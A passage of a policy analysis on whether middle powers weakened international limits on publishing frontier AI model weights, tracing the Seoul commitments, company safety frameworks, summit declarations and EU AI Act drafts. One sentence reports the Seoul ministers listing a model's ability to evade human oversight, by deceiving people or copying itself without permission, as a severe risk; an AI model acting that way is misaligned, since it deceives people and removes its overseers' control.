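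### The security phrase came from Washington

Seven American companies had accepted the phrase "proprietary and unreleased model weights" ten months before Seoul. It appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of eight promises that the Biden administration obtained in July 2023. The list of good practices in the Seoul commitments is a condensed version of those eight promises, in the same order. A comparison of five of them shows how much the drafters kept:

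| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by simulated attack ("red-teaming") | For misuse, societal risks and national security concerns | For "severe and novel threats" |
| Sharing information | Among companies and governments, on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, among other things | "Information sharing", without details |
| Security | "Cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" | The same words |
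| Marking AI-generated content | Provenance data, watermarks or both | No technique specified |
| Public reports | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and societal risks | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses |

The drafters shortened most of the promises but copied the one on weights in full. That promise concerns theft and leaks. In the 2023 text, the White House explained that companies would treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", give access only to staff who needed it, and store the weights securely "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release".

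The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the seven companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven signed again at Seoul. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 three days before the Washington announcement. It could promise to protect unreleased weights and still publish finished models, but a promise to withhold weights would have forced it to change its strategy or refuse to sign. Llama 2 was outside the scope anyway, because the promises applied only to models more powerful than any already available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

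The Biden administration's announcement included a point about considering security risks before release, but neither the list of promises nor the Seoul commitments includes it. This difference between the two Washington texts is the closest thing to a narrowing in this history, and it arose in a deal between the US government and American companies. It may not have been a narrowing, since even the first draft of the promise could have been about theft.

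Middle powers had some access to those talks. The administration consulted Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, among others, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. India or the Emirates could have used the consultation to object to a stronger clause, but the consultation itself is not evidence that they did.

### The signatories from middle powers

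Six of the original sixteen signatories came from middle powers: Mistral AI (France), Cohere (Canada), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (the United Arab Emirates). India and Japan had none. Judging by METR's lists, the four later signatories were Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and Minimax from China.

The Technology Innovation Institute, which publishes the open-weight Falcon models, is a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government. Its signature on the Seoul commitments is therefore close to a promise by the Emirati state, or at least by part of it.

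Every signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework sets out the company's thresholds and what it will do if it reaches them. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. The table combines METR's comparison of those twelve with the list of missing frameworks in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Signatory | Framework by December 2025 | Capability thresholds | Security for weights | Conditions for halting deployment |
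|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Samsung Electronics | Only for AI that runs on devices | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |
| Mistral AI | No | – | – | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | – | – | – |

G42 is the only one of the six whose framework has both a threshold and a condition for halting deployment. One threshold is crossed when a model enables someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon. Cohere's framework deals mainly with more common harms, such as malware, sexual exploitation of children, discrimination and insecure code, and has no threshold for dangerous biological capabilities.

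METR has no category for whether a company would publish the weights of a dangerous model. Its category on weights covers preventing unauthorised access, so Cohere's "yes" there is not evidence about deliberate release. G42 promises to halt deployment, but as with paragraph IV of the Seoul text, it is unclear whether publishing weights counts as deployment.

Nine of the eleven American signatories published frameworks, compared with three of the six from middle powers and none of the three from China. Five of the six companies with no framework of any kind are known for open-weight models: Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu. The sixth is Inflection. One explanation is that companies that publish their best models have the most to lose from writing down a point at which they would stop. But these companies are also smaller than Google or Microsoft, and several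 could argue that they had no frontier model to write about. Meta and Nvidia also publish open weights, and both wrote frameworks.

A company could also publish a framework without keeping the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, judged in February 2025 that most signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had fallen short on at least one part.

Mistral's case is the most relevant to the middle powers, since the company had also lobbied in Brussels over the EU AI Act. Mistral signed the commitments but published no framework, which made its own promise nearly meaningless. This weakened the commitments in practice, but it isn't dilution, because the text stayed the same. There is also no evidence that the French government encouraged it.

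### Meta's rules for publishing weights

Meta wrote a limit on open release into its own framework. Meta (2025) sorted frontier models into three levels of risk, according to how far they would help someone carry out a scenario that could lead to catastrophe, such as a small group making a biological weapon:

- Moderate: the model gives no significant help. Meta may release it.
- High: the model gives significant help but would not by itself make the scenario possible. The rule is "Do not release". Only a core research team has access while Meta tries to reduce the risk.
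- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta stops development.

In the same document, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly. The rule for the high risk level governs release, but Meta sets the threshold, runs the tests and can rewrite the rule.

Meta rewrote its framework in April 2026. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, lists "open release" as one of several forms of deployment, alongside internal use and closed release. The Seoul signatories had left open whether open release counts as deployment. Meta confirmed in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that the same standards apply to open models, closed models and models that customers reach through Meta's servers. It also promises to update its public report on a model's risks if it first offers the model as a closed service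 and later publishes the weights.

Other changes in the second version make the framework stricter in some ways and looser in others. Meta now looks at whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a dangerous scenario, which is easier to meet than the earlier "uniquely enable" and so could cover more models. But in the introduction to the first version, Meta promised to "stop development" of a critical model whose risk it could not reduce, and the matching sentence in the second version refers only to a set of measures. Meta has also dropped the statement that it intends to keep releasing models openly, and now describes sharing weights as a benefit when this is "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework".

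Meta published the new version together with a safety report on Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured and did not present the closed release as a safety measure, which suggests that the framework was not the reason for it. Four months later, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised those of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported. The framework clearly allows Meta to publish strong models, but it is harder to tell from these cases whether it would make Meta withhold one.

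### What the ministers agreed

States made a separate promise in Seoul. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued a statement saying they planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Australian Government's copy of the statement lists two kinds of ability that might pose such risks: a model's ability to give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and its ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

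France, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates all signed. A release provision needs a threshold, and these states agreed to help find one, which is mild evidence that they were not trying to prevent limits. The evidence is only mild because the ministers planned to define when a risk is severe without settling what a developer should do at that point. A government could accept that a model poses a severe risk by helping bioterrorists and still argue that good safeguards make it fit to publish.

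The ministers also accepted a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. The phrase covers open-weight models but does not single them out, since it also covers free chatbots that run on a company's servers. The ministers came closest to endorsing openness when they promised to help small firms, researchers and individuals get access to "AI-related resources" while protecting intellectual property. Like the Hiroshima code, their statement contains no compromise sentence on the benefits and risks of open models that would suggest delegations had argued about them.

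China took part in the discussions but did not sign, according to the UK government. Zhipu, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, had signed the company pledges the day before. A shared threshold would still have lacked the support of the state whose companies supply many of the strongest open models.

This work does not seem to have produced an agreed set of thresholds, and thresholds for open-weight models were still missing in 2026. Neither the United States nor Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, signed the Paris statement.

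Lawmakers and regulators have since taken up thresholds too. METR notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable levels of risk. Both leave much of the choice to the developer, as the Seoul commitments did, so there is still no common threshold of the kind ministers hoped to set.

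### A proposed ban above 10^25 operations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, did propose a clear rule on releasing models for Seoul. Its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* urged the participating countries to prohibit the open-sourcing of models trained with $10^{25}$ or more floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs in training. CFG argued that such models might help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that misuse takes few resources once the weights are public.

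The threshold came from the EU AI Act, where it triggers extra duties for developers. CFG proposed using it for a prohibition because nobody yet knew what models above it could do or how safe they were, though CFG did not claim that all of them were dangerous. It wanted to raise the threshold if models above it proved safe, but also to lower it periodically, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing. A real agreement would need someone with the authority to decide between raising and lowering it.

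A rough calculation shows which models the ban would have covered. The computing needed to train a standard language model is about

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. In July 2024, two months after the summit, Meta published Llama 3.1 in several sizes. The largest had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens of training data, so

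$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

The ban would have stopped Meta from publishing the model. Meta could still have published the version with 70 billion parameters, since training it on roughly 15 trillion tokens took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ floating-point operations.

The limit would also have spared most national projects, because most of the models they train from scratch are too small to reach it. Even a model with 70 billion parameters would reach it only if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. This supports CFG's claim that the limit would not affect most research and innovation with open models. Middle powers had a stronger reason to oppose the ban because they would lose new foreign models to adapt.

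Neither the company commitments nor the declarations show any trace of the ban. A delegation may have raised it in private, but there is no sign of that. On this evidence, CFG's paper is advice from outside the talks and does not meet the first condition for blocking, which requires a proposal in the negotiation itself. There is also no record of a middle power objecting, and no visible change to attribute to such an objection, because the wording on weights was already in the text that seven companies had accepted in Washington.

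The claim that a ban would have been adopted without French or South Korean opposition is even weaker. A ban in the company pledge would have needed the consent of Meta, which was about to publish a model above the threshold, and one in the ministerial statement would have needed the consent of the United States, which was still studying the question. Even if a French or South Korean objection were documented, it probably would not have been decisive.

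A more modest amendment, adding a sentence stating that "deploy" includes publishing weights, would have had better prospects. It would have made paragraph IV an explicit, though voluntary, provision on releasing weights. Meta might still have signed, since its own framework of February 2025 applied its limits to open releases. A government that had such a sentence removed from a draft could fairly be said to have diluted the commitments, but there is no record that anyone proposed one.

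## Summit declarations: how the host sets the agenda

Unlike the Seoul commitments, which needed companies' signatures, a summit declaration needs those of governments. The host government usually has the most influence over the text. It chooses the themes and the guests, sets up the working groups and circulates the first draft. When delegations disagree, it also decides which disputes ministers will spend their limited time on. As in the G7, a host that dislikes limits on publishing weights can write a draft without them. Any government that wants them must then decide whether to contest the draft shortly before the leaders arrive.

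A small model shows how far this power goes. Score the strictness of a release provision from 0 (no provision) to 10 (a ban on publishing any frontier model's weights). Let $h$ be the score the host prefers and $m_i$ the highest score that government $i$ would accept. If every government has to agree, and none would refuse to sign because the text is too weak, the final text scores

$$x = \min(h, m_1, m_2, \ldots, m_n).$$

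Suppose the host wants 6, most guests would accept 4 and the United States would accept 1. The result is 1. If the host wants 0, the result is 0 whatever the guests would have accepted. A host can therefore keep a limit out on its own, but it needs the other governments' agreement to put one in. If another government is also at 0, the host's preference makes no difference, because the text would be the same under a different host.

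The model fits APEC, a forum of 21 Asia-Pacific economies that works by consensus, better than it fits AI summits. At an AI summit, a government can decline to sign the declaration and the host can publish it anyway, as France did in 2025.

The table compares what governments agreed at four meetings.

| Text | Severe risk | Capability thresholds | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None, but calls for "appropriate evaluation metrics" | Nothing |
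| Paris statement, February 2025 | No catastrophic risk named; governments "note" earlier voluntary commitments | None | AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | "potential security aspects" need more study | None | "Open-source AI applications", "where appropriate" |
| Chengdu Statement, July 2026 | "deliberate misuse of AI", listed with data breaches and online scams | None | Support for open-source models with "strong security assurance" |

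### Bletchley: catastrophic risk, but nothing on release

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and gave much of the first day to roundtables on misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of human control. The declaration reflects those choices. Its signatories, including France, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, agreed that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

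The governments promised risk-based policies, safety tests and more transparency from developers, and accepted that national approaches might differ. None of this restricts the publication of weights, so a developer could find a model dangerous and still publish them, as under the Hiroshima code.

Britain in 2023 was the host most likely to propose a release provision. But Rishi Sunak had said a week before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate AI. For the summit, his government published a paper on nine safety practices for frontier developers, whose headings placed weights under security controls. The US government had just ordered its study of open weights, so it was unlikely to agree to a firm limit on them.

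Open models were controversial at the time. On the eve of the summit, more than 70 people, including Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, signed a letter organised by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, arguing that openness makes AI safer. The subject also came up at the summit, but the roundtable summaries that Britain published do not attribute views to particular governments, so they can't show whether France, for example, opposed a limit. Ministers could also have disagreed about open models in a roundtable without anyone proposing a clause about them for the declaration.

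### Paris: a broader agenda and two missing signatures

France named the next full summit, held in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. France organised the work around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety became one part of the theme on trust. France settled on this broader approach during 2024, while Biden was still president, so it wasn't simply adapting to the Trump administration.

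The final statement has a short passage on safety. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", which mainly concerns disinformation. They did not name biological weapons or loss of control, and they did not take up the thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to have ready for Paris.

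Openness, by contrast, became one of the statement's priorities. The word "open" is used very broadly there, as the first in a string of adjectives about AI in general, and has no connection with weights. The summit also launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects with an initial $400 million, whose work includes more open data and tools. India co-chaired the summit, and its prime minister, Narendra Modi, called in his opening speech for open-source systems that would increase trust. Both chairs thus favoured openness, but no public account shows which of them supplied which words.

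AI safety campaigners had already complained that a draft leaked shortly before the summit contained little on severe risks, so it is unlikely that a last-minute objection created the gap. The leak is consistent with the French drafters having left the subject out from the start, though one late draft can't show what earlier ones contained or what other delegations had asked for.

The United States and Britain both declined to sign, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. The British government complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The American reasons must mostly be inferred from Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry and said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

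Britain's complaint comes closest, in the record of these summits, to a government asking for more on security and not getting it. There is little basis for reading it as a demand for a release provision, because national security covers many issues and the British government did not mention weights in its explanation. A British comment on the French draft asking to restore references to severe risks or thresholds would, however, be good evidence that France had diluted the statement.

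### New Delhi: open source "where appropriate"

India had its own reasons to promote open models when it hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. Mittal (2026), in *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, describes three decades of government policies favouring open-source software, particularly in public procurement. She cites a survey by India's competition authority in which 76% of Indian startups built their AI applications on open-source technology. The Indian company Sarvam AI trained two language models on government-subsidised computing and released both under a permissive licence.

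India also welcomed open models from abroad, though it was wary of some foreign services. The government restricted DeepSeek's own app and website because they sent users' data to servers in China. Mittal reports that in closed-door discussions, Indian policymakers treated DeepSeek's release as a technical asset and as evidence that a country could build good models with limited computing power. A rule that kept DeepSeek's weights private would have denied India that asset.

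Given this enthusiasm, the sentence on open source in the New Delhi Declaration is surprisingly cautious. In the version published by Vikaspedia, an Indian government portal, "Open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can help AI systems to spread and adapt across sectors. There are three qualifications in it:

- The subject is applications, not models or weights. A free program that identifies crop diseases would count even if it sent farmers' photographs to a closed model.
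- "Other accessible AI approaches" gives equal credit to cheap or free access to closed models.
- "Where appropriate" lets each government decide when open source is a good idea.

Mittal sees the declaration as India's attempt to anchor its position internationally, but accepts that it treats openness as suited to some contexts and not others. The wording supports only a weak version of this reading, because a government that banned the publication of dangerous weights and one that left everything to developers could both sign it without contradicting their own policies.

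India also advanced its agenda through the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The declaration describes the charter as a voluntary and non-binding framework to "promote access to foundational AI resources", support local innovation and strengthen resilient AI ecosystems. Foundational resources could well include model weights, along with computing and data, so a binding version might have conflicted with a later limit on release. But the signatories only "take note" of the charter, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without approving its contents. They also agreed that it should respect national laws, which would allow a country to ban the publication of some weights.

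The declaration contains even less support for limits. On security, the governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that allow innovation. They also welcomed the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of shared tools and benchmarks, along with a voluntary guidance note. The text on the declaration's seven themes uses the word "voluntary" nine times and never uses the word "risk".

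Mittal followed ten public discussions at the summit and found that malicious use of open-source AI remained a major concern for many participants, and that the spread of AI agents could make it worse. None of this appeared in the declaration. The panels were not part of the negotiations, so the concern would enter the text only if a delegation chose to raise it. A subject can therefore be left out of a declaration without anyone vetoing it.

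Much of the discussion of safety instead concerned open tools for testing models. Participants broadly agreed that countries with few resources should share benchmarks and other testing software, and some pointed out that open tools are of limited use if the people who run them keep the results secret. Sharing these tools is sensible for smaller countries, which could use them to check foreign models in their own languages. It would also provide some of the tests needed to apply a capability threshold, but it would not establish what a developer should do when a model fails one of those tests.

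Companies at the summit made separate promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultures. Neither promise limits what a developer may release. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) argues that the commitments aimed for large-scale deployment of AI, with little regard for harm to people or the environment. At Seoul, companies had promised to hold back models whose risks they could not reduce, but India evidently asked them for different promises.

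The United States signed the New Delhi Declaration after refusing to sign the Paris statement, but it was no more willing to accept international control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser who led its delegation, rejected global governance and centralised control of AI, as he had at the UN Security Council in September 2025. The declaration's voluntary measures were much easier to reconcile with that position than a common limit on publishing weights would have been.

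India had reason to want the signature of the United States, the largest AI power. It had recently joined Pax Silica, an alliance that the United States organised to secure critical minerals and cooperate on AI infrastructure. No public document shows that India softened the declaration for Washington's sake, but a host that wants the United States to sign has good reason to avoid clauses that Washington has already publicly rejected.

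Vikaspedia, drawing on the Indian government's press office, gives the official count of endorsers as 91; Mittal gives the earlier figure of 88. They include the United States, China, Russia, Britain and the EU, a breadth that is easier to get when a declaration requires little of its endorsers.

Supporters of openness were disappointed too. Chandrasekhar and Ávila, who both work with the Open Knowledge Foundation, welcome the declaration's attention to open source but find no concrete commitments to it. By contrast, they say, recent trade agreements oblige governments to let commercial digital services operate freely and to protect trade secrets more strictly. Their examples include the agreements between the United States and India and between the EU and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. If India used its position as host to seek international support for open models, it secured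 very little that is binding.

### Paragraph 15 of the Chengdu Statement

The clearest endorsement of open models came from a meeting chaired by China. In July 2026, digital policy ministers from all 21 APEC economies met in Chengdu. Of the five middle powers most relevant here, only Japan and South Korea belong to APEC, so France, India and the United Arab Emirates had no part in the endorsement.

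Unlike the governments at New Delhi, the APEC ministers referred to models. In paragraph 15 of their statement, they noted the important role of "trusted open-source approaches" and urged each other to support open-source models and other projects with "strong security assurance through development and deployment". They said this support should respect security, data protection and intellectual property, and they encouraged cooperation with open-source communities.

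Grammatically, "strong security assurance" in paragraph 15 limits which models the ministers encourage governments to support, though it could be read as a condition on release. A government that funds a model without such assurance is doing something the ministers didn't encourage, but it isn't breaking a rule, and a private developer that publishes one has no duty under the paragraph. For example, South Korea could reasonably apply paragraph 15 by giving grants only to open models that had passed a test of whether they help with biological weapons. A company whose model failed would lose the grant but could still publish the weights.

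The ministers did not define security assurance either. In software engineering, it usually means evidence that a product resists attack and contains no hidden flaws. A model could meet that standard and still give good instructions for making a pathogen. A wider reading would include resistance to misuse, but open-weight developers would struggle to assure this "through deployment" because they can't control what others do with downloaded copies. Taken strictly, the wider reading would rule out support for most powerful open models, which the ministers surely did not intend in a paragraph written to encourage open source.

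The vague wording probably helped governments agree, since the United States and China can both support trusted open models while each has its own companies in mind. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* quotes the Chinese chair, Li Lecheng, as calling the text the first APEC AI statement to secure ministerial cooperation on open source. It also cites Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, who says the phrase gives hesitant governments a way to test and verify open models before using them. She thinks the debate has moved from whether models should be open to whose models regulators and businesses will trust.

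Severe risks hardly figure in the rest of the statement. In paragraph 12 the ministers acknowledged "deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies", but they expressed deep concern only about online scams. They set no threshold and acknowledged that members take "different approaches" to AI policy. The next day, a wider APEC forum in the same city issued its own statement, which also supported open-source models with strong security safeguards, according to MLex's *APEC economies issue AI-cooperation statement at China forum* (2026). APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) reports that participants thought the next challenge was to put AI to practical use rather than to build more powerful models. Because the forum focused mainly on adoption, a delegation would have had little occasion to bring up the release of frontier models.

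### What the leaders kept at Shenzhen

APEC's leaders met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026, again with China as chair, and dropped the endorsement of open source. Neither their main text, the Shenzhen Outlook, nor their accompanying statement on employment mentions it. The English version of the adopted Outlook (APEC, 2026) refers mostly to "digital and emerging technologies". Its paragraphs on innovation mention AI only in the title of the APEC AI Initiative, a programme from the previous year, when South Korea was chair.

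The Chengdu Statement still stands, but the leaders gave it little weight. The Chinese version of the Outlook, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), lists the digital and AI ministers' meeting among many that the leaders "note" took place. The leaders used a warmer verb, "commend", for the results of the foreign and trade ministers' meeting.

China had wanted more on AI. On 16 November, at the last meeting of senior officials before the summit, it proposed a statement on the digital economy, AI and human welfare. The statement called for wider use of AI and for action on the risks of developing it unsafely, according to *أبيك" يشدد على الاستخدام الآمن والموثوق للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم النمو الشامل* on the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. The next day, the Chinese chair of the senior officials told reporters that members had discussed the safe deployment of AI in depth and reached an important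 consensus on AI, CNA reported in *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*.

The leaders then adopted a statement on jobs, APEC's *亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026). It covers training, workers' rights and help for small firms, and mentions AI only in the name of the earlier initiative. The statement probably came from China's proposal, since the subjects overlap and the leaders issued no other statement of the kind, but nobody has published the drafts that would confirm this. If it did, the reference to unsafe development disappeared within three days.

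A dispute over vocabulary seems to explain at least part of the change. According to the Japanese news agency Jiji Press' *ＷＴＯ・多国間重視は見送り＝２年連続、経済統合構想は前進*, the Trump administration wanted to call AI "superintelligence" (SI), and other members apparently disagreed. The phrase "digital and emerging technologies" avoided both terms. Taiwan's delegation confirmed that the words "AI" and "SI" were among the main points in dispute but warned against reducing the dispute to one between the United States and China. UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向*, which reports these remarks, adds that China had hoped for agreement by the evening of 17 November and did not get it.

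The argument still shows in the differences between the Chinese and English versions. In the Chinese version, the leaders encouraged action against the misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", which closely follows the wording from Chengdu. The English version has "digital and emerging technologies" instead. The Chinese translators may have worked from an earlier draft or preferred the familiar term.

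No such trace explains why paragraph 15 was dropped. The leaders may have considered open source too technical for a text that also had to cover trade, energy, food and corruption. Someone may have objected to the paragraph, or it may have been cut along with most other references to AI. The last explanation seems most likely, since a sentence about open-source models is hard to write without mentioning AI. The omission is not evidence that opponents of open weights won, any more than the lack of a release provision is evidence that supporters did.

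Shenzhen also shows the limits of a host's power. Observers had expected AI regulation to be one of China's main themes, but the Outlook only praises APEC's efforts to advance discussions, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) points out. China chaired the meeting and had a proposal ready, and ministers had agreed on much of the language in July, but it still could not get a leaders' text that dealt with AI by name. In the model's terms, the host wanted a fairly high score on AI risks and some other member would accept only a low one.

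### Did the hosts push release limits aside?

France and India may have used their summits to push aside work on release limits. Or they may have recorded a preference that the largest powers shared, so a different host would have made little difference.

The argument that the host displaced earlier work is strongest for the Paris summit. France chose a broader agenda that gave no prominent place to the Seoul ministers' work on thresholds, and this set back any later attempt to write a provision on model releases. France made this choice before Trump returned to office, when the US government had just decided to monitor open weights and might have been willing to discuss when they would become dangerous.

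But France had obvious reasons for its broader agenda that were unrelated to open weights. It wanted investment in French AI, and many poorer countries wanted a summit about access to the technology. Thresholds apply to closed models as well as open ones, and a French official who found the earlier summits too gloomy could have given safety a lower priority without considering Mistral's releases. Nobody has produced a note or an account of the talks that links the agenda to those releases.

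The Bletchley summit is the best evidence that hosts' support for openness does not explain much of the absence of release limits in summit declarations. Britain was more worried about catastrophic risk than any later host, and the Biden administration attended, yet the declaration contains no limit on release. The absence of limits can therefore be explained without a pro-open host. By the time India hosted, the US government was promoting open-weight models and rejecting global rules, so the US value in the formula was at or near zero. India's own preference, however strong, could hardly have lowered the result further.

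The Chengdu text supports the same conclusion. Along with 19 other members, including Japan and South Korea, the United States and China agreed to encourage open-source models, and neither of the two needed a middle power to draft the wording. Both might still accept some limits, since supporting secure open models is compatible with withholding a few dangerous ones, but their agreement shows that by 2026 openness was no longer a special cause of the middle powers. Mittal makes a similar point about New Delhi, where delegations could agree on openness because it served different interests, such as fairness for poorer countries, national independence and technical coordination.

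As with the Hiroshima code, the American position explains less well why the declarations have no softer clause, such as one asking developers to consider the risks before they publish weights. Britain could have proposed one in 2023, and France or India could have included one later without burdening their own companies much. Nobody has yet shown that any delegation asked for one.

Switzerland, which has its own open model, Apertus, will host the next summit in 2027. Mittal suggests that it may encourage discussion of making open source the default for publicly funded code. She also thinks the talks are likely to turn to whether open models could feasibly serve as shared infrastructure. A government that wants a release provision could publish its proposed wording before the Swiss circulate a draft. If the draft then omitted it, the proposal would at least be on record, and the Swiss would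 have to explain the omission.

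## The EU AI Act: a negotiation with a record of objections

The EU AI Act is binding law, and the institutions that negotiated it left a written record. The European Parliament voted on a position, three governments objected in writing, and two drafts from the final weeks of negotiations are now public. Readers can therefore compare what a government asked for with what it got, which they cannot do for the Hiroshima code or the summit declarations.

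EU laws also don't need unanimity. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, must then agree on a text. They do the final bargaining in closed meetings called trilogues. On most subjects, including this one, stopping a text in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47% of the population in 2023, so they needed only one more government to block a text.

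### What the Parliament proposed

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI. The Parliament also wanted to regulate the underlying models, which it called foundation models. It adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Article 28b of that text listed what a developer had to do before making a foundation model available, such as reducing foreseeable risks, testing the model and documenting it. The duties expressly covered models "provided under free and open source licences", as quoted in *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), an analysis by the European think tank Open Future. Article 28b was therefore a mild release provision. It set conditions on publishing weights, but a developer could document the risks it was unable to reduce and still publish.

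The Parliament's text was also ambiguous. According to Recital 12b, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, putting open-source components on an open repository should not count as placing them on the market, so a developer that posted its weights on Hugging Face could have argued that Article 28b never applied. Open Future pointed this out and asked the negotiators to fix it. It wanted open models to stay within the law, but with lighter duties than models that companies sell or run at large scale.

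### The paper of November 2023

By autumn, Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, was offering a compromise with stricter duties for the most powerful models. On 9 November, governments including France, Germany and Italy objected in a Council working group to any rules on foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the Parliament, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he thought the law's chance of passing was "maybe 0% or 10%".

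Italy, France and Germany set out their position on 18 November in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself, so the law should regulate applications. For foundation models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the principles of the G7's Hiroshima process. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document on matters such as the model's size, intended use, limits and safety tests. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them after a study of their likely effects if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem. The governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", the kind of compromise Spain was offering.

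The paper doesn't mention open source, weights or limits on release. Its one use of the word "openness" concerns competition in digital markets. The governments' proposal would also have freed closed American models from binding duties. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the law would then have covered ChatGPT in high-risk uses but not GPT-4, the model behind it. A government mainly concerned with protecting open weights would more naturally have asked for an exemption for open models.

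### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha had to do with it

Most accounts attribute the three governments' position to pressure from two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Taylor Wessing describes a sudden U-turn "under pressure from national AI companies", which feared that heavy regulation would disadvantage them against American and Chinese competitors. Tech Policy Press published the same account, so the two are not independent sources.

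There is good evidence that the governments had Mistral and Aleph Alpha in mind. France and Germany argued in the talks that companies such as Mistral would suffer, according to the IAPP. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, led the company's lobbying, and Fortune describes the German government as an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha. The evidence that the companies changed the governments' minds is weaker. Reuters wrote only of an "apparent effort to support local startups", and no published letter or draft shows that either company supplied the governments' wording.

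Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a lobbying paper from September 2023, had already urged negotiators to concentrate on risks from the application of foundation models. Microsoft was an American company and the main backer of OpenAI, whose best models were closed, so the argument was not limited to European companies or developers of open models. Mistral had begun publishing weights that same month, but it objected to the cost of compliance, an objection any small developer could have made.

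### Two drafts, eight days apart

The Spanish presidency sent governments a full draft on 28 November, the day after another round of talks ended without progress on foundation models. It appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). A later draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dates from 6 December, two days before the final political deal. Both drafts replace "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and single out models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

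| Subject | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Computing above which the law presumes high-impact capabilities | $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{25}$ operations |
| Testing to a standard protocol | Every general-purpose model | Only models with systemic risk |
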